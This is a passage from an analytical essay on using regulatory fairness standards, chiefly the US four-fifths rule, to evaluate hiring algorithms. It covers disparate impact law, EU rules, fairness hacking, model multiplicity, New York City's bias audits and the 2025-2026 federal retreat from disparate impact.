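A company can pass the counterfactual test and still commit disparate treatment. The bank in the earlier redlining example scores applicants by neighborhood to reject Black applicants. Changing the race on an application would not change the score, but the bank still intends to discriminate.

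Demographic parity resembles the first step of a disparate impact case because both compare selection rates without considering qualifications. But Title VII doesn't require equal rates, and it expressly says that employers need not give preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance. In *Watson*, four justices worried that lawsuits based on statistics would push employers to quietly adopt quotas, and argued that high standards of proof should prevent this.

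An employer with equal overall selection rates can still face a discrimination claim. Under the Guidelines, agencies look first at the "bottom line", the selection rates for the whole hiring process, and usually stop there if they find no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written examination had a disparate impact on Black candidates, but the employer promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones overall and used that bottom line as its defense. The Supreme Court ruled that a favorable bottom line did not prevent the candidates from challenging the examination. A developer who measures demographic parity only at the end of the process could therefore miss a gap at an earlier stage that leads to a lawsuit.

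Qualification becomes relevant at the second step, where a model with unequal selection rates can be lawful if it predicts job performance well enough. This answers part of the standard objection to demographic parity. The law still differs from equalized odds and calibration, which also depend on who is qualified but require certain rates to match across groups. A validity study of the first kind mainly has to show that people who do better on the test also do better in the job.

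The third step can even favor a model that violates equalized odds over one that meets it. Suppose the employer could use a different assessment that selects 46 people from group A, 38 of them qualified, and 42 from group B, 26 of them qualified.

| | Original model, A / B | Alternative, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 / 38 | 46 / 42 |
| Qualified among them | 40 / 24 | 38 / 26 |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 76% / 87% |
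| False positive rate | 20% / 20% | 16% / 23% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.91 |

With either version, the employer hires 88 people, 64 of whom are qualified, so a plaintiff could argue that the two are equally effective and that the employer should use the one with the smaller gap. A supporter of equalized odds would prefer the original.

The employer could not safely produce the same numbers by giving group B a lower cutoff, because that would treat applicants differently by group. In a related case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the New Haven fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the department had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim. Raghavan and Kim report that many technical methods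 for equalizing selection rates use each applicant's group as an input, and that fear of liability has limited the use of these methods in hiring. An employer therefore has more freedom to look for a better assessment than to adjust the results of the one it has.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. It applies when a neutral practice puts people with a protected trait at a "particular disadvantage". The practice is still lawful if it is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and the means are proportionate. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska et al., 2026) explains that courts judge each case on all its circumstances. No fixed ratio defines a particular disadvantage. A court could find that a system discriminates even though it meets a fairness metric, or accept one that fails the metric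 because the employer has a good justification.

In the hiring example, a European judge would start from the same selection rates of 38% and 50%. The judge would then decide whether the 12-point gap was a particular disadvantage, and whether the model's accuracy justified the gap for that job. An impact ratio of 0.76 might therefore be lawful for one job but not for another.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for companies that develop hiring systems, which it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 concerns bias in the data used to train, validate and test a system. Article 72 requires developers to monitor the system once it is in use, including for discriminatory results. According to He and colleagues, the Act doesn't specify how to design this monitoring or name a fairness metric. The duties for hiring systems were originally due to start in August 2026,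 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Monitoring is also harder in Europe because employers often lack the necessary data. The US Guidelines tell employers to keep records of their selections by race and sex. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act allows an exception for detecting bias during development, but He and colleagues find that it doesn't extend to monitoring after release. Employers can rarely rely on applicants' consent instead, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse.

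The researchers designed a system that avoids giving the employer this information. After applicants have received their results, an independent organization collects the data with their consent. It then calculates the rates for each group using multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several organizations compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other. The researchers tested the system at a European job platform with more than 10 million candidates.

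The platform's staff still needed to know which results should trigger an alert, and asked for recommended thresholds. Neither EU discrimination law nor the AI Act provides any, so a European company that wants a numerical threshold has to choose its own or borrow one.

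## The case for adopting the regulatory definition

The staff of the European job platform wanted to take their threshold from somebody else. There is a general argument that developers should do this whenever a regulator provides a standard:

1. A developer who evaluates a model for fairness has to use some standard.
2. When base rates differ, no standard meets every reasonable criterion.
3. Moral and statistical arguments have not settled which criterion to use.
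4. Regulation supplies a standard, and there are reasons to defer to it that don't apply to a standard the developer picks for itself.

The conclusion is that the developer should evaluate the model by the regulatory standard.

The case for the regulatory definition depends mainly on the claim about deference. Five reasons support that claim: public authority, legal exposure, comparability between products, protection against self-serving choices, and the lack of records of who was truly qualified. Some of these reasons would support a different standard equally well.

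The clearest regulatory standard is the US four-fifths rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the legal definition, disparate impact, as "statistical parity by another name". Although that is true only of the first step of a court case, it means a developer who adopts the rule uses an existing formula for a different reason. The rule also specifies the threshold, the groups and the reference group.

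### Developers who already start from the law

Of the 18 hiring vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed, 15 mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact for their own products. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about removing bias relied on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule.

The company pymetrics scores job candidates on how they play a set of games. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company says it tests its models against the four-fifths rule before release and retrains them if necessary. Kelly Trindel of pymetrics, explaining fairness through US law, writes that compliance experts consider a hiring procedure fair only if it involves neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents pymetrics as a good example of accountable AI, but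 raises the possibility that hidden assumptions about the data or the training could undermine the compliance test.

The lending company Upstart also accepted a legal standard, in a 2020 agreement with the civil rights organization NAACP LDF. Under the agreement, a law firm serving as independent monitor would choose tests suited to US lending law to determine whether Upstart's model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict as well. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says that the monitor found no pricing disparities but found approval disparities for Black applicants, and that the oversight ended in an impasse. The parties reached this impasse even though the legal test had given them a shared question to investigate.

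### Public authority over a contested question

Choosing a fairness criterion means deciding who bears the model's mistakes. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model is fair and both be right, because they use different definitions. Some researchers would therefore leave the decision to policymakers. An elected legislature answers to job applicants as well as employers, whereas a hiring vendor answers to its clients, who don't include the applicants its model rejects.

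This reason supports the general duty to justify unequal outcomes more strongly than it supports the 80% figure. Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII, but the figure has much less democratic authority because it came from four agencies that called it a rule of thumb. The argument also holds only if the government represents the people the model affects. If a law excluded a group from certain jobs, a developer would have no moral reason to defer to it.

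### When lawmakers have not decided

Deferring to lawmakers makes sense only if they have made a decision, and in *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue that lawmakers mostly haven't. They imagine a court system choosing a tool to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. One tool is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. A second distributes its errors evenly by race and sex but makes slightly more of them in every group. A third is as accurate as the first and as even as the second, but uses more sensitive personal data. The court could not use any of the government frameworks they discuss to decide among these tools. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires accuracy, privacy and protection against bias without ranking them.

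Bambauer and Zarsky call this abdication and complain that lawmakers combine it with ad hoc criticism. Once a company has made a trade-off, a critic can always find some measure on which its system does badly. They point to a medical review that criticized one set of heart-risk scores for steering Black patients toward lower-risk treatments and, in the next paragraph, criticized another set for steering them toward higher-risk ones.

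Bambauer and Zarsky advise developers to start by fixing every flaw they can without making the system worse in another respect. One hospital algorithm used patients' past health costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients had declined treatment more often, for financial and other reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients. A better prediction target could have reduced this bias without reducing other kinds of fairness. Once only real trade-offs remain, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any conscientious choice as "fair enough", unless a statute, regulation or court ruling has explicitly set the priority.

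Bambauer and Zarsky's position therefore supports the regulatory definition only where the law is clear. Elsewhere, it leaves the choice to the developer. The four-fifths rule probably isn't clear enough, because it helps agencies decide when an employer must justify a gap in selection rates but doesn't give equal selection rates priority over accuracy or equal error rates. Bambauer and Zarsky also regard equal outcomes as the most demanding idea of unbiased AI, and warn that pursuing them can reduce accuracy and widen gaps in error rates.

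A supporter of the regulatory definition could limit the argument to areas where the law is explicit, or could argue more ambitiously that a regulator's threshold is better than the developer's own choice even when no law requires it. Public authority can't justify the broader claim, so the supporter would have to defend it with the other reasons for adopting the definition.

### Legal exposure

A company that could face a lawsuit over its selection rates has good reason to calculate them first. Under Title VII, employers are responsible for their hiring decisions even when they use a vendor's model. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that vendors may have adopted the four-fifths rule because their clients want to avoid legal risk. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) argues that European legislators should write margins into the law so that developers know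 how to avoid legal trouble. According to the paper, this would also make it easier for individuals to bring discrimination cases.

But legal exposure only gives a company a reason to know its impact ratio; it doesn't show that the ratio measures anything important. Relying on the ratio can even encourage worse practice, because if a vendor's model has a passing ratio, its clients don't have to do the validity study that the Uniform Guidelines would otherwise require. Raghavan and colleagues note that validation then looks like a business decision instead of a legal requirement.

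Changing a model to improve its ratio also carries a legal risk. The change can amount to disparate treatment, as in the New Haven case, although calculating the ratio does not.

### Comparing one product with another

An employer buying a hiring tool needs a way to compare vendors. In 2019 HireVue advertised a "bias-mitigated" assessment, while Knockri said its AI was unbiased because of its "full spectrum database". An employer cannot use these statements to compare the tools, but could compare their impact ratios. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) reports that pymetrics released its auditing software, audit-AI, as open source. The software runs compliance checks from the Guidelines, so other vendors could calculate the ratio the same way.

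Even with a common formula, two vendors' impact ratios are comparable only if both tested similar applicants and selected a similar share of them. In the hiring example, the ratio is 0.33 if the employer selects only applicants who score 1.0, 0.76 with a cutoff of 0.5, and 0.68 with a cutoff of 0.2.

Industry could also achieve comparability without a government. The Brookings Institution report *Fairness in machine learning: Regulation or standards?* proposes that industry bodies develop a fairness standard, much as engineers developed the Wi-Fi standards. Most consumers can't test a product for unfairness themselves, so certification would signal quality to them.

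### Choosing the metric that flatters the model

A developer who can choose among dozens of metrics can usually find one that the model passes. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They trained a model on a US medical survey to predict patients' use of care, and calculated 12 fairness metrics by race. Four pointed to a bias against white people and eight to a bias against Black people. When they compared widowed people with everyone else, two metrics pointed to a bias against widowed people and ten to a bias in their favor. An engineer could support either conclusion by choosing which metric to report.

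The engineer could also keep the metric and change the groups. The survey contained 134 yes-or-no traits, enough for some large gaps to appear by chance. The 12-percentage-point gap in true positive rates by race was statistically significant as a single test but not after correcting for 134 tests.

A regulatory standard limits both kinds of manipulation because someone other than the developer fixes the metric and the groups before the model exists. It can also protect honest developers. Sylvester and Raff (2018), in *What About Applied Fairness?*, argue that any reasonable metric is better than none, and that critics shouldn't attack teams for choosing the "wrong" one. In their view, Northpointe seems to have made a good-faith effort to make COMPAS fair and still received damaging publicity, which could discourage other companies from addressing fairness at all. If a regulator had named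 the metric before Northpointe released COMPAS, critics could have objected to the regulator's choice instead of Northpointe's.

Sylvester and Raff's argument supports having a default metric, since a default would save developers the effort of choosing. But it supports any other reasonable metric as much as the regulatory one. They also propose research on software that selects a metric automatically, for instance whichever one the model can best satisfy for a fixed loss of accuracy. Selecting a metric that way would come close to automating the practice Meding and Hagendorff warn about.

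Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers choose and justify a metric in advance and, in the long run, register it publicly before they build the model. This works without a regulator, but a developer could still register a metric it already expects to pass. A developer can't do that if a regulator chooses the metric, though it can still train the model to pass a test it knows about. Raghavan and Kim list gaming among their concerns about using selection-rate tests as training targets.

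### Working without a record of who was qualified

Employers rarely know how rejected applicants would have performed. They need that information to calculate the true positive rate, but not the impact ratio. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) recommends selection-rate criteria whenever developers have no reliable record of the true outcome and can't produce one.

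This is a strong practical reason to use selection rates, but it applies whether or not a regulator endorses them. It supports the regulatory definition only because US agencies happened to choose a selection-rate test. The Brookings report mentions equal opportunity as an example of a minimum that regulations could set, and an employer subject to that rule would again need the missing records.

### Other ways to choose

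Some researchers have written decision guides that match a metric to the situation. Ruf and Detyniecki's "Fairness Compass" is a decision tree whose first question is whether a law, regulation or internal policy aims to correct existing inequalities between groups. If so, the tree leads to demographic parity or a closely related metric. Otherwise, the developer answers questions about base rates, the reliability of the records and the harm of each kind of error.

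Suppose the employer in the hiring example has no such policy and believes the difference in base rates is real. If it doesn't know how rejected applicants would have performed, the tree still leads to selection rates. If it has complete records, the tree leads toward equal true positive rates, because being hired is a benefit.

The flowchart by Barr and colleagues uses 12 criteria and also recommends demographic parity where equity rules, such as the EEOC's guidelines, apply. Elsewhere the two guides can conflict. If the records of who was qualified may be biased, Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria that depend on those records. Barr and colleagues recommend group criteria in that case because those criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If base rates differ substantially, Barr and colleagues generally advise against criteria for yes-or-no decisions, while Ruf and Detyniecki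 still allow them. A developer who wants a guide to settle the matter therefore has to choose between the two. The guides are more useful for making developers explain their choice, and the online version of the Fairness Compass lets developers record their reasons at each step.

Another possibility is to let the people affected help choose the metric. The Brookings report recommends involving several stakeholders, including users, in the choice, ideally before release. If rejected applicants had a say, the chosen metric could be more legitimate for that product than a national rule of thumb from 1978. But whoever picks the participants can influence the choice, and different panels could choose different metrics for similar products, which would make the products harder to compare.

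The Brookings report also compares regulation with industry standards, finding that standards are generally more flexible, quicker to develop and easier to adopt across borders, while regulation is easier to enforce. It recommends using both, with regulation as a mandatory baseline and standards as a guide to best practice. The two may conflict. Raghavan and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association's principles for employment tests explicitly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes, and focus instead on whether a test systematically over- or underpredicts for a group. A vendor could meet these principles and fail the four-fifths rule, or the reverse.

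Finally, a developer could report several metrics. Meding and Hagendorff argue that reporting every metric can produce contradictions, and that some metrics may have no good justification in a given case. But they also think a full report can expose hidden moral assumptions, provided the developer explains why it dismissed some of the results. For the original hiring model, the report would show equal true and false positive rates, a 17-point gap in PPV and an impact ratio of 0.76. Readers would learn more than from the ratio alone, but they still wouldn't know whether the employer should use the model. The developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by committing to the regulatory test in advance and publishing the other metrics beside it.

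### A default for evaluation, not a theory of fairness

The five reasons concern who should choose the standard, what a company risks, and what people can compare, manipulate or measure. They can justify making the regulatory definition the default, which developers use unless they have a good reason not to, but none of them implies that equal selection rates make a decision fair.

Suppose the employer switches to an assessment that works as well as the old one for group A but provides no information about group B. The employer is then, in effect, picking 40 of B's 100 applicants at random, and we can expect 12 of them to be qualified.

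| | Group A | B, original model | B, uninformative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| Qualified among them | 40 | 24 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | – | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Four-fifths rule | – | Fails | Passes |

The original model fails the test, although it gives equally qualified people the same chance. The new assessment passes, but a qualified applicant from group B has half the chance of one from group A. The employer could also make the original model pass by rejecting three more people from group A, which would help nobody in group B.

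Meding and Hagendorff found a similar blind spot when they simulated an algorithm that was much more accurate for one group than for another. Demographic parity was one of three metrics that showed no significant bias.

The case for this default is also weaker in some places than in others. A European company that borrowed the American ratio would gain no legal protection or democratic authority from it, but would still have a number that it hadn't tailored to its own model and could calculate without outcome records. That may be enough to justify using the ratio to trigger an investigation, but not to decide whether the company may release the model.

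A developer can add stricter tests without giving up any of these advantages, and often should, because legal minimums give companies no incentive to do better, as the Brookings report points out. Replacing the regulatory test requires more justification. Equal opportunity may be the better main test if, for example, the developer has reliable records of who was qualified. But the developer should choose the test before seeing the results, or outsiders cannot tell a principled exception from fairness hacking.

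## Whether a legal threshold works as an evaluation metric

US enforcement agencies apply the four-fifths rule to an employer's past selections to decide whether the employer should justify them. A developer who adopts the rule as a default applies it to an unfinished model and can change the model or the test data until the ratio passes, which may make the ratio much less meaningful.

### How a doctrine became a ratio

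Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists reduced a three-step legal inquiry to one number. They focus on *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015). By its definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if the minority group's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the majority group's. Watkins and Chen compare this with the Uniform Guidelines and find several changes:

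- Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a low ratio as evidence. Under the new definition, a low ratio settles the question.
- The Guidelines cover employment. The new definition covers any yes-or-no decision.
- The Guidelines compare each racial, ethnic or sex group with the most selected one. The new definition allows only two groups and compares the minority with the majority.

The last change can reverse a result. Suppose the employer in the hiring example had the same selection rates, 50% for group A and 38% for group B, but most of its applicants came from group B. Dividing the minority's rate by the majority's would give 1.32, which passes, while the ratio under the Guidelines would still be 0.76, which fails. The result also depends on which outcome the developer counts. The ratio between the rejection rates, 50% and 62%, is 0.81, which passes.

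Watkins and Chen surveyed seven software packages for testing fairness in 2022, and six suggested an 80% threshold. The four packages with public download counts had more than 600,000 downloads in total. The documentation for one of them, Aequitas, applies the threshold to other metrics too, such as false positive rates. In the instructions for audit-AI, the pymetrics software, four-fifths is described as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another company uses the threshold in a tool for mortgage lenders, although the main US fair lending regulations don't mention it. Microsoft's Fairlearn doesn't suggest a threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for one there and then borrowed 80% from IBM's toolkit.

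This evidence shows how widely the 0.8 threshold has spread, but not that it has harmed anyone. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on how the toolkits affect people, and that it is hard to prove the 2015 paper caused the toolkits' choices. Feldman and colleagues had also said they chose 0.8 only for convenience of notation. The critique applies most strongly to companies that present a passing ratio as proof of legal compliance. A developer who knows the rule is only a rule of thumb could still use it as a metric if it works well during development.

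### Judging a past practice and building a future model

Raghavan and Kim doubt that a legal threshold works as an evaluation metric. When a court or agency reviews an employer's past decisions, the applicants are real and the selections are final, so a gap in selection rates is a reasonable starting point for an investigation. During development, however, the ratio of those rates, called the impact ratio, becomes a target. A developer can set the training software to find the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Hiring vendors often do something similar by hand. They test a model, remove inputs that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes.

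Industrial psychologists have long calculated the ratio before releasing a test, but they weigh it against the test's validity and try to understand how the test behaves. According to Raghavan and Kim, automating the search removes much of that understanding. The developer may never learn which alternatives the software rejected. The chosen model might also rely heavily on where candidates went to school, which the developer would have ruled out if anyone had thought of it.

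The ratio can also improve without helping any qualified applicant. Suppose the employer selects two more people from group B, both unqualified. Group B's selection rate rises from 38% to 40%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.80, which passes. The employer still selects 24 of the 30 qualified applicants from group B, but the qualified share of those selected from group B falls from 63% to 60%.

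The ratio is also harder on selective employers. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81. Yet if each had 1,000 Black applicants, the first would need to hire only five more of them to close the gap, and the second would need to hire 170 more.

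### Choosing the test data and the applicant pool

A court can examine the people who actually applied. A developer has to guess who will apply, and the verdict depends on the guess. The hiring model selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. If that stays true and group A's selection rate remains 50%, the ratio varies with the share of group B that is qualified:

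| Qualified share of group B | Selection rate for group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 40% | 44% | 0.88 |

Raghavan and Kim conclude that a vendor can't certify that a model passes in general, and that sometimes no useful model will pass in two places at once. Test data with the right mix of races and sexes doesn't solve the problem, because the people in each group must also resemble future applicants in education, work history and anything else the model uses.

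A developer can exploit this to pass. Adding five typical qualified applicants from group B to the test data would raise the group's selection rate to 42 out of 105, or 40%, and the ratio to 0.80. The model and its effect on real applicants would not change. If a model fails only when the gap is also statistically significant, the developer can use a smaller dataset, which makes significance less likely.

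A regulator could try to prevent this by holding the test data itself. Raghavan and Kim think that would often be impractical, since a model that scores video interviews has to be tested on recorded interviews, and one that scores questionnaires on completed questionnaires. The regulator might have to collect a new dataset for every product.

Some tools don't even have a definite applicant pool. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches a job platform and recommends the ten best candidates to a recruiter, although none of them has applied. Suppose it recommends six people from group A and four from group B:

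| Pool | Size, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the platform | 500 / 500 | 1.2% / 0.8% | 0.67 |
| People in the same industry | 300 / 200 | 2% / 2% | 1.00 |
| People with the required qualifications | 150 / 80 | 4% / 5% | 0.80 |

The software appears to disadvantage group A, group B or neither, depending on the pool, so a developer who sees these figures before choosing the pool can choose the result.

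### Passing in testing and failing in use

Even an honest developer can pick a model that passes the threshold by luck. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses "discrimination-hacking", or d-hacking, to mean searching through models until one looks fair on a particular sample. Unlike the fairness hacking described earlier, this can happen even when a regulator has fixed the metric.

They trained four common types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time splitting the data at random into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 percentage points compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in its best run the gap was 6.7 points, smaller than any other type's gap on the same split. A developer who reported only that run could present the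 type of model with the largest average gap as the fairest.

Black, Gillis and Hall chose that run to show that d-hacking is possible, so we can't infer from it how often developers are misled. A second experiment didn't depend on picking a favorable run. They trained and tested models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region.

| Type of model | Gap in Suffolk County | Gap in the more rural area |
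|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 points | 12.1 points |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 points | 30.6 points |
| Random forest | 1.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |

The gap grew for every type, and the model that looked fairest in testing was no longer the fairest in use. Both also happened when they trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee. These demonstrations are small, but they agree with a larger study of US census data by Ding and colleagues, who found that moving a model from one state to another unpredictably raised or lowered its accuracy and fairness.

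Black, Gillis and Hall point out that courts already demand robust statistical evidence from plaintiffs, and they want companies that claim their models are fair to meet a comparable standard. At a minimum, a developer should measure the gap on many splits of the data and report the margin of error, as developers already do for accuracy. It should also register its testing plan in advance and record every analysis it runs.

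They also suggest that regulators test models on a hidden population, much as they test banks against hypothetical crises. This proposal faces the obstacle Raghavan and Kim describe, so it is more practical for loan applications, which contain similar information at every bank, than for video interviews. Developers can also learn to pass a hidden test by taking it repeatedly, so the regulator would have to keep changing the data.

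### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Choosing among many models can also narrow a gap in selection rates with little loss of accuracy. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that each prediction problem has one best model, so that narrowing the gap must reduce accuracy. In practice, many models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. For example, if the best achievable model misjudges one person out of ten, that person could be any of the ten. The gap between groups can widen or narrow depending on who is misjudged.

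For example, the original hiring model and the alternative assessment described earlier are both right about 160 of the 200 applicants, but the model's impact ratio is 0.76 and the assessment's is 0.91.

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always an equally accurate model with less disparate impact. They cite research by Coston and colleagues, who varied part of the training process for a criminal risk score. Some of the resulting models were within 1% of the original's accuracy and had a racial disparity in selection rates that was more than 10% lower. At Upstart, the independent monitor also found several models that reduced the disparity for Black applicants and performed about as well as the original.

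Even if a better model exists, the improvement may be small, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute. In the hiring example, a perfect predictor would have an impact ratio of 0.60, and no equally accurate alternative could raise it. A change that narrows the gap for Black applicants can also widen it for Hispanic applicants. The company also has to decide how much two models can differ in accuracy and still count as equally accurate. Black, Koepke and colleagues would base this decision on whether the difference matters to the organization using the model.

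Developers are unlikely to find less discriminatory models unless they look for them. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that employers, landlords and lenders should have a legal duty to search for them before using a model with a disparate impact. Under the usual account of the law, the plaintiff has to identify an alternative at the third step of the case, but rejected applicants rarely have the data or computing power to do this, while the company already builds and compares many versions of its model. Their proposal would make a reasonable search part of the company's justification at the second step. Whether a search was reasonable would depend on the cost, the methods available in the industry and the size of the disparity, and the company would have to document why it stopped searching.

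No court had addressed such a duty when they made this proposal, though they find some support for it in older appeals court decisions. During the search, the developer can vary the inputs or the training settings and use applicants' race or sex only to compare the finished models. They argue that this should not count as disparate treatment.

However, searching for a smaller gap also makes d-hacking possible. If a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, some of the improvement will probably be luck. The developer should therefore set aside some data before the search and use that data to measure only the final model.

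### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish impact ratios. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their website and notify job seekers that they use the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

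The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it produces a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which can be very different from the share the employer selects. In the hiring example, the median score is 0.2, and 50% of group A and 38% of group B score higher, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.76. If the employer selected only applicants who scored 1.0, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.33.

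The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. City officials left it to job seekers to use the published figures, and expected publicity to encourage fairer tools.

Few employers have published anything. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many it didn't cover, a situation they call "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit.

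In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

Researchers found that many audits lacked information about applicants' race or sex, and that these gaps could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose an audit lists 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and reports selection rates of 50% and 42%, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants from group B hadn't stated their group and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.70.

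Almost all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. This might mean that most tools select groups at similar rates, or that vendors adjust their tools to reach the threshold. But employers with low ratios also have a reason not to publish them, since doing so could help someone sue for discrimination. The published audits therefore can't show how common large disparities are, or whether the law has reduced them.

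Enforcement has been weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

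Some of these failures come from how the law was written and enforced. A public collection of audits and better rules on scope would help. But even a complete set of impact ratios wouldn't show whether the tools choose qualified people or whether a fairer tool was available.

### Evaluating by the whole legal procedure

A supporter of the regulatory definition can accept most of these criticisms and reply that developers have borrowed only the first step of a disparate impact case. Developers could also follow the other two steps, which concern the employer's justification and possible alternatives.

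Raghavan and Kim propose that audits before release keep the comparison of selection rates, partly because biased records of who was qualified can't distort it, and add three measures. The first is predictive validity, or how well the model predicts the outcome, measured at the cutoff the employer will use. The second is differential validity, or whether the model predicts equally well for each group. The third, for models that produce scores, is calibration within each group.

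A full evaluation would then contain:

1. The selection rates for each group in a stated applicant pool, with the margin of error and results for each place where the company will use the model.
2. Evidence that the model predicts job performance, overall and for each group, along with an account of how the developer measured performance.
3. A record of the search for less discriminatory models, with the chosen model's results on data that played no part in the search.

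Applied to three versions of the hiring model, it would give these results:

| | Original model | Two more unqualified people from B | Alternative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 76% / 87% |
| Qualified share of those selected, A / B | 80% / 63% | 80% / 60% | 83% / 62% |

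The four-fifths rule alone would accept the second version and reject the original. The full evaluation shows that the second version improves only the ratio, and that the alternative reduces the disparity much further without losing accuracy. By comparing true positive rates (80% and 40%), the full evaluation would also catch the assessment in the earlier example that passed the four-fifths rule but gave the employer no information about group B.

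The full procedure gives up some of the ratio's advantages because it needs records of who was qualified, which employers often lack. Raghavan and Kim answer that developers have outcome records for the people in their training data, even though nobody will have them for every future applicant. But if those people are past employees, they may differ from the applicants the employer turned away, and their performance reviews may be biased. The records may be biased if the best model for one group differs greatly from the best model for another, although researchers are still working out how to apply this check to complex models.

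Because the test data may not match the real applicants, the developer should compare selection rates again once the model is in use. For the same reason, Raghavan and Kim argue that passing an audit should never protect a company from a later discrimination claim. If it did, companies would have more reason to manipulate the audit.

The larger drawback is that the procedure doesn't produce a verdict by itself. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy justifies a given gap, and whether the alternative's larger gap in true positive rates matters. Raghavan and Kim's measures don't settle this, and calibration goes beyond what US law requires. Developers who turned to regulation to avoid such choices will have to make some of them anyway. They can at least do so before testing begins, by writing down the applicant pool, the gap that will trigger a search, and the loss of accuracy they will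 accept.

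## What happens when regulations change or disagree

A developer who adopts a regulator's fairness test needs to plan for the regulator withdrawing it. Since April 2025, US federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule, while many states and the European Union still have rules against unjustified unequal outcomes.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

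In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when enforcing discrimination law. The EEOC, the Justice Department and the Department of Energy withdrew their guidance on the doctrine in 2025, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race or national origin in programs that receive federal money.

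More agencies followed in 2026:

- In March the Labor Department sent the White House a rule to repeal parts of its anti-discrimination regulations, as Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reported.
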